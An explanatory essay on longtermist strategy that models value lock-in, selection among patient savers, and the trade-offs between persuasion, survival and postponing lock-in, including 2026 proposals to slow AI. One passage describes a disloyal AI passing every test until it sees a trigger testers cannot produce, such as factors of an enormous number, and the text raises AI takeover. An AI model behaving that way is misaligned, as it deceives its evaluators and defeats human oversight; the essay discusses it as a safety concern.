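Values could also become fixed without a world government. Parents and companies might design new people or AI systems to share the moral views of the time, which would remove the disagreement between generations that has often changed moral views. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself incapable of doubt. In space, if defenders can always hold a star system, whoever claims it first could keep it forever. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of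 light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A group with a modest lead on Earth could therefore end up owning most of the reachable universe.

He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) by about a third. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than extinction and AI takeover. He does not derive the figure from a model, so it is best read as an informed guess.

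MacAskill makes a good case that early events could have permanent effects, but it is harder to know which of those effects would be good. Dictatorship is his clearest example of a bad one. People who seize total power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to critics. For most other events, such as one democratic country gaining a lead over another, it is much less obvious whether the effect would be good or bad.

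### How soon AI could fix values

MacAskill thinks AGI will very probably arrive this century, and most likely within two decades. As a rough guide, he cited 2025 forecasts from the site Metaculus that gave one version of AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Fixing values might take longer, because developers may need extra time after the first AGI to build systems that are stable enough.

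It is less clear whether developers will be able to control an AGI's goals by then. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that people knew less about how to predict and control advanced AI than other people. They suspected that enough time and effort would solve the problem, but did not try to estimate whether developers would solve it in practice.

One way to check an AI's goals would be to study its internal computations. A team at OpenAI worked out in great detail what a small part of one neural network does, but people could not examine a whole large network at that pace. Finnveden and colleagues think AI tools could eventually do much of this work. Assadi is more doubtful. He thinks that if future systems resemble much larger versions of current ones, they may understand their own code hardly better than we understand our brains.

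Developers could also test how an AI behaves in simulated situations, but a disloyal AI might pass every test by behaving well until it saw a signal that it could easily recognise but testers could not produce, such as the factors of a particular enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI closely whenever something so unprecedented appears.

These difficulties are reasons to doubt that a reliable AGI institution will exist soon, but they do not show that one is impossible. If AGI arrives before developers can control its goals, an AI takeover becomes more likely than a lock-in that humans intend.

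### How far selection could get first

Christiano expects machine intelligence to copy values accurately, which would also let whoever is in power preserve their own. Selection might therefore operate at full strength only between the first accurate copies and lock-in. Before those copies exist, it would have to work through human heirs and institutions.

In the simple model of two savers, little might change even if values copied perfectly from 2026 onwards. The following table assumes patient people have a discount rate two percentage points below everyone else's, and gives their share of all wealth when the competition stops.

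| Year when competition stops | Patient people start with 1% | Patient people start with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 2100 | 4.2% | 33% |

If competition stopped in 2045, influence would be distributed much as it is today. A lock-in in 2100 would give patient people a larger gain, but only if they were already fairly common. Competition could stop before 2045 if AGI arrives sooner, or continue well beyond 2100 if nobody uses AGI to fix values.

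AI could also speed up selection. If AI investors thought and traded 100 times faster than people, and discounted the future by their own sense of time, they could fit 230 years of competition into a little over two years. But if human owners still decided how much to save, their discount rates would apply to calendar years. In the simple model, where the return on wealth doesn't affect the result, the patient owners would still need 230 years.

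## Preventing disruption compared with spreading altruism sooner

If competition between values ended in 2045, selection would hardly have begun, and even by 2100 it might not have got far. People who want altruistic values to prevail in the long run could persuade more people to adopt them now, protect civilisation from destruction, or delay the point at which values become fixed. The best choice depends largely on how likely values are to become fixed early.

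### A model with four numbers

A small model makes this easier to see. Its numbers are only illustrative.

- *S* is the chance that civilisation avoids destruction, meaning extinction or a takeover by AI that creates nothing of value.
- *L* is the chance that values become fixed before selection has worked, if civilisation survives.
- *a* is the altruists' share of influence now.
- *b* is the share they would have after selection had run its course.

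Suppose the value of the future is proportional to the altruists' final share, so that a future they control completely is worth 1. A civilisation that survives is then worth *a* if lock-in comes early and *b* if it does not, and the expected value of the future is

*S*(*La* + (1 − *L*)*b*).

The table gives the value of changing one number by one percentage point, starting from *S* = 0.8, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9.

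| | *L* = 0.9 | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value before any change | 0.144 | 0.400 | 0.656 |
| One point more of *a* (persuasion) | 0.0072 | 0.0040 | 0.0008 |
| One point more of *S* (survival) | 0.0018 | 0.0050 | 0.0082 |
| One point less of *L* (avoiding early lock-in) | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |

If early lock-in is very likely, raising the altruists' share today by one percentage point is worth four times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point, because today's distribution of values will probably be permanent. The extra point of survival is worth ten times as much as the point of persuasion if early lock-in is unlikely, because selection will raise the altruists' share to 90% provided civilisation survives. The two are worth the same when *L*, the probability of early lock-in, is about 56%.

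Avoiding early lock-in adds the same amount in every column and is the best of the three options when *L* is between about 33% and 80%. This helps Christiano's case, because the disruptions he wanted to prevent could lock in values early as well as destroy civilisation. On these numbers, a point of persuasion beats both ways of preventing disruption only if the chance of early lock-in is above 80%.

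The least certain number is *b*. In the economic models, selection favours patient people but does not favour altruists among them. If altruists have the same share of patient people's influence as of everyone's, *b* equals *a*, and postponing lock-in gains nothing. Persuading patient people would then raise both *a* and *b*, so a point of persuasion would add 0.008 whatever the chance of lock-in, compared with 0.001 for a point of survival. If fanatics would win a long competition and leave altruists with only 2%, each one-point reduction in *L* would make the future slightly worse. Christiano's strategy therefore works only if selection favours good values, or at least values much better than those of the people in power today.

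The model also assigns zero value to everything non-altruists do. Survival is worth less than in the table if they would do harm, and more if they would do some good.

### What a point would cost

Raising *S* by a point may cost much more or much less than raising *a* by a point. When *L* is 0.9, money spent on survival does more good than money spent on persuasion only if a point of *S* costs less than a quarter as much as a point of *a*. When *L* is 0.1, persuasion does more good only if a point of *a* costs less than about a tenth as much as a point of *S*.

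If everyone had equal influence, a point of *a* would mean about 80 million converts, and very few movements have ever grown that large. But influence over advanced AI may be far more concentrated. If a few thousand engineers, executives and officials decide which values AI systems preserve, persuading a few dozen of them might be enough. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann is unsure whether advocacy does more good than shaping technology directly, but thinks a promising approach is to combine the two by influencing the people who shape the technology.

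Baumann also thinks a small minority could achieve much of what a majority would. Most people care little about farm animals, yet basic welfare laws and stunning before slaughter prevent a large part of the animals' suffering. If future suffering is mostly a side effect that people could avoid with little sacrifice, the first few altruists would do far more good than later ones. A point of *a* would then be worth more than the model implies when altruists are rare, and less once they are common.

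The choice also depends on how much other people already spend on each cause. A commenter in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, argued that work against extinction is easier because many people want it to succeed, while work on values is more neglected. A cause with few supporters has more inexpensive opportunities left, but fewer allies to help pursue them.

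### Survival and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) makes a comparison much like the model's. He divides the problem into surviving (the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century) and flourishing (the expected value of the future if we do avoid it). In his main illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future where it does is worth 10% of the best feasible one.

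Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add a 20% chance of such a future, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. With a 95% chance of survival and a future worth 5%, the ratio rises from 36 to 361.

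MacAskill's illustration matches the four-number model when early lock-in is certain, since a surviving civilisation is then worth *a*, which is 0.1. If *L* is 0.1 instead, a surviving civilisation is worth 0.82. Eliminating destruction would add about 16% of the best possible value, and perfecting the futures in which civilisation survives would add about 14%. Most of the disagreement between MacAskill and Christiano is therefore about how good the future will be without further intervention.

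MacAskill adds an argument he credits to Trammell. A world that only just escapes extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so its future will probably be worse than average. If such futures were worth half as much as others, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth half as much too.

Even so, MacAskill gives improving flourishing and preventing extinction roughly similar priority, because he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve flourishing. A participant in the forum's *Discussion Thread* for a debate on this choice was more hopeful and suspected that improving the future is not much less tractable than preventing extinction. The participant also thought that much of the work on AI risk serves both aims.

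Work on flourishing also differs from persuasion. MacAskill's examples include preventing a few people from gaining too much power, giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. Several of these would mainly reduce *L*. He warns against committing to any particular vision of the ideal future and would rather aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low and many moral views would flourish.

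### Whether advocates cancel one another out

Tomasik made the direct case for persuasion earlier, in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* (2013). He argues that even someone who doesn't share his fears about suffering in space should prefer spreading values to preventing extinction. His example is building support for creating "utilitronium", or matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Few people work on this, and he thinks values are easier to change than whether humanity goes extinct, so in effect he expects raising *a* by a point to take little effort. But he admits that the number of people who come to support utilitronium may depend mostly on factors outside anyone's control.

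Vallinder lists Jacy Reese Anthis and a co-author among those who have proposed changing values as a promising way to affect the long-term future. One common proposal is to expand the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take seriously, to include all animals and any digital minds that can suffer.

Two months after Tomasik's essay, Christiano published his post against moral advocacy. According to Baumann, its main objection is that spreading values is often a zero-sum game. If one group campaigns for its values, others will campaign for theirs, and nothing changes overall.

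The model can turn this objection into a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both do worse if both do so. Suppose that lock-in is certain, civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving, and two groups with opposed values each have half of all influence. With the same effort, each group can either take one point of influence from the other or raise the chance of survival by one point. The expected value to each group is as follows:

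| | Group 2 works on survival | Group 2 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 works on survival** | 0.410 each | 0.397 for group 1, 0.413 for group 2 |
| **Group 1 campaigns** | 0.413 for group 1, 0.397 for group 2 | 0.400 each |

Each group gains by campaigning, whatever its rival does. But if both campaign, their efforts cancel out, and both end up worse off than if they had both worked on survival.

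*Considerations for growing the pie*, a forum post that recommends enlarging the total over taking a larger share of it, quotes Christiano's response to problems of this kind. He says he would often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even with no realistic hope of getting anything back, and thinks the same reasoning may apply more strongly to groups. Behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which side they will be on, everyone would prefer a world in which people enlarge the total. He also gives a practical reason, which is that altruists can achieve much more with the rest of the world's support, and people are more likely to support a cause they already think is good than an attempt to steer the future away from their values.

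The post adds that anyone who seeks power for their friends should expect those friends to be wrong about some important things. It still allows for reciprocity towards people who do not cooperate.

A commenter replied that the people who win in real life focus on taking the largest share while telling everyone else to enlarge the total. The commenter proposed creating institutions that stop people from taking everything at the end. Free software licences, for example, prevent the leader of a project from shutting out the people who built it. A political version might be a rule that no government or company may use a jointly developed AI to seize permanent control. Such a rule would lower *L*.

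In reply to the zero-sum objection, Baumann argues that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare. He adds that widening the moral circle seems roughly neutral even for most people who disagree with it, particularly if the alternative is more egoists. Advocacy can also benefit every side by giving people arguments that help them work out what they would believe on reflection. Where interests do conflict, political groups already promote their own priorities and then compromise, for instance in a parliament. He thinks this works reasonably well, though not perfectly.

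These replies answer the objection for some kinds of advocacy. An argument that helps people notice suffering they would want to prevent is different from a campaign that works only because people encounter it first. Tomasik also accepts that purely self-promotional advocacy wastes resources. But even efforts to widen the moral circle have opponents, because a convert who starts spending on animals spends less on something else, and meat producers could lose a lot. How much other people lose when an advocate succeeds depends on the cause, and the model's *a* doesn't include any of these losses.

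### Effects that fade

Persuasion is also worth less if its effects do not last. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the distant future becomes harder to influence faster than it becomes more important. He points out that altruists need to predict how their actions can make the future better, not just what the future will contain. Anyone can predict that the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but nobody can do much about it. Someone who shines a laser pointer into the sky can predict that some of its photons will be crossing distant space in a billion years, but those photons do not matter.

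Tarsney focuses on a possibility he calls "Weak Attractors", in which an intervention makes a good state of the world, such as just institutions or a wider moral circle, noticeably more likely in 100 years but no more likely in a million. History gives some reason to worry about this, because it is hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their choices even centuries ahead, though Tarsney mentions founders of family fortunes as a possible exception.

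He compares interventions in two models in which influence fades with time. In one, humanity stays on Earth and eventually stops growing. In the other, it settles space, and the value it can create grows with the cube of time because the settled region expands in every direction. A simplified calculation shows how different these cases are. Suppose that an intervention's effect has a probability *r* of being cancelled each year.

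1. After *t* years, the chance that the effect remains is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>.
2. If every year is equally valuable, the expected total is the integral of *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> over all future time, which is 1/*r*. At 1% a year, the effect is worth as much as one that lasts exactly 100 years.
3. If value grows as *t*<sup>3</sup>, the total is proportional to the integral of *t*<sup>3</sup>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, which is 6/*r*<sup>4</sup>.
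4. Making *r* ten times smaller therefore multiplies the first total by ten and the second by 10,000.

With cubic growth, a 1% chance that *r* is ten times smaller than expected would contribute about 100 times as much expected value as the other 99%. Tarsney thinks the case for focusing on the far future is robust if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

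Lock-in makes fading less of a problem, because a change in values only has to last until values become fixed. The next table applies this to the first column of the earlier table, where *L* is 0.9 and a point of persuasion would add 0.0072 if it did not fade.

| Yearly fading | Lock-in in 2045 | Lock-in in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0060 | 0.0034 |
| 3% | 0.0041 | 0.0008 |

If lock-in comes in 2045, persuasion still adds more than raising the chance of survival by a point, which adds 0.0018, but at either rate of fading it now adds less than lowering *L* by a point. If lock-in comes in 2100 and values fade by 3% a year, persuasion adds the least of the three. Advocates who expect an early lock-in can therefore tolerate faster fading than those who expect a late one.

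Baumann doubts that the effects of advocacy must fade, since they could grow if converts persuade others. He concedes that campaigns can provoke a backlash that pushes values back to where they were, as the Westboro Baptist Church's campaign against gay people may have done. But he cites the spread of democracy, feminism and anti-racism as evidence that values do not always return to a fixed equilibrium. He also thinks advocacy can matter even if values later revert, because the people it inspires may help shape important events in the meantime.

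The effect of ensuring humanity's survival can also fade, and Tarsney includes that survival among the goals that might be weak attractors. If civilisation faced a 0.1% risk of destruction every year forever, saving it today would add only 1,000 years on average. The yearly risk has to fall at some point for saving it to add billions of years.

### When speed matters

Making good events happen sooner may seem extremely valuable. In 2003 Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by colonising space later than it could. The local supercluster contains perhaps 10 trillion stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. Bostrom called this loss "astronomical waste".

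Bostrom argued that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should prioritise reducing existential risk over advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can realistically hasten colonisation by years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total, about the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk.

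The same reasoning applies to spreading altruism sooner. If a campaign makes altruists dominant a century earlier than they would have been anyway, the direct gain over a billion-year future is less than one part in 10 million. If speed matters much, it must be for some other reason, such as its effect on what happens in the meantime.

Hanson wants to hasten "Long View Day", when the dominant actors care about the distant future. His reason, given in *Long Views Are Coming*, is that short-sighted decisions put the future at risk, for instance when people tolerate existential risks they could avoid. Vallinder explains why hastening the day could help even if it is certain to come. People will invest more in preventing extinction once concern for the distant future is dominant, so an earlier date means less time at high risk.

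Suppose the yearly risk of destruction is 0.1% until long-term values become dominant and almost nothing afterwards. Making them dominant ten years sooner removes ten years of risk and raises the expected value of the future by about 1%. The percentage is the same whether they would otherwise have become dominant in 50 years or 500. If their dominance only halved the risk, the gain would be about 0.5%.

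This could explain why Christiano still favoured some persuasion. In the model of two savers, if patient altruists start with 10% of wealth and a discount rate two percentage points below everyone else's, they reach half of all wealth in about 110 years. If they start with 11%, they get there about five years sooner. At a yearly risk of disruption of 0.1%, that would raise the expected value of the future by about half a percent, which is 0.0035 when *L* is 0.1. In the earlier table, a point of persuasion was worth only 0.0008 in that case, so most of its value would come from reducing the risk of disruption. Even with both effects, a point of persuasion would do about half as much good as a point of survival.

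Vallinder adds the condition that people who care about the distant future must also think humanity's survival would be good. Those who expect the future to contain mostly suffering may not think so. Hanson admits that patient rivals could also fight over what the future should be like. The risk of war might rise if two fanatical states took longer views and each became determined to control the next million years.

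Hanson nonetheless sees hastening long views as a "race to the top" that needs little coordination. Each nation, firm or family gains by learning to plan better, so people can help the world by helping a group they already belong to. He advises making long-term planning more reliable rather than simply promoting whatever plans advocates favour now. He suggests longer lifespans might also help, but isn't sure, since even immortals can favour the short run.

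People who care mainly about those already alive have another reason to value speed, because most people alive today will die before humanity settles other galaxies unless technology advances quickly. Bostrom thought a utilitarian with this view would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive. The same trade-off comes up in debates about slowing AI.

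### Postponing lock-in

Vallinder fears that people will fix their values too early, and adds that people are bad at deliberately designing institutions. Something that works well now may also stop working when conditions change, and future generations will probably find some of today's values as defective as we find those of the past.

Vallinder discusses MacAskill's idea of a morally exploratory world, in which societies keep their options open and try different ways of living. Free speech would let people consider more ideas, relatively free migration would let them leave places that work badly, and international rules would stop any one country from dominating the rest. Vallinder suggests locking in only features that prevent worse kinds of lock-in and help people find better values.

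He warns that even a democratic world might explore very little. During the COVID-19 pandemic, no country allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test the vaccines developed in early 2020. If separate governments act this much alike, a world government could leave even less room for experimentation.

Vallinder also asks whether a long-term project's result would have happened anyway. Preventing a permanent dictatorship does better by this test than spreading values that selection would spread later.

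However, keeping options open can conflict with survival. A powerful world government might prevent nuclear war but lock in bad values. In the four-number model, reducing *L* by one point justifies giving up as much as 3.5 points of survival if *L* is 0.9, but only about 0.8 points if *L* is 0.1. People who disagree only about the chance of lock-in can therefore reach opposite views on whether to create such a government.

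### Proposals to slow AI development

Several proposals in 2026 aim to postpone or restrain the development of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. Lawfare interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, about the plan. He and his co-authors think a delay is necessary to stop the disruptive effects of highly capable AI from outweighing its benefits.

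Delays on this scale would be too short for selection to have much effect. If patient people begin with 10% of wealth and have the same two-point advantage as before, a two-year slowdown would raise their share to about 10.4%, and waiting from 2026 until 2040 would raise it to about 13%.

A short delay could still change *S* or *L*. In two years, researchers might learn how to control an AI's goals, and governments might agree on limits to what any one government may do with AI. If this raised the chance of survival by two percentage points, the expected value of the future would rise by 0.0036 when *L* is 0.9 and by 0.0164 when *L* is 0.1. If it lowered the chance of early lock-in by two points, the expected value would rise by 0.0128 for either value of *L*.

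Delay also has drawbacks. Suppose civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes, and safe superintelligence would end that risk. Waiting two years would then reduce the future's expected value by 0.2%, so the delay would have to raise *S* by at least 0.16 points to be worthwhile. Waiting 14 years would require a rise of about 1.1 points. People alive now would also wait longer for the benefits, including any medical advances that might save them.

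*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* acknowledges such downsides but argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably use a good deal of restraint, especially as it approached the most powerful systems. It makes a particularly strong case for "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Gaining this ability has smaller downsides than using it, and people needn't agree now about how dangerous AI will be.

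How people use the extra time matters at least as much as how long they have. If developers stop for two years and then build the same systems under the same rules, they have only delayed lock-in. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a convention at which countries that verifiably pause AI development may send delegates to draft treaties. The treaties would cover restrictions on AI, investment in safety, newly available resources on Earth and in space, the protection of democracy, and rights for digital beings. Countries would have a reason to pause because only those that did could help write the rules. Many of these rules would directly affect whether anyone could fix their values permanently.

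A badly designed slowdown could make matters worse. If only the most careful developers stopped, less careful ones might reach superintelligence first, which would lower *S*. If a single government gained the power to inspect and shut down every large computing centre, it might be able to build a superintelligence in secret while everyone else waited, which would raise *L*.
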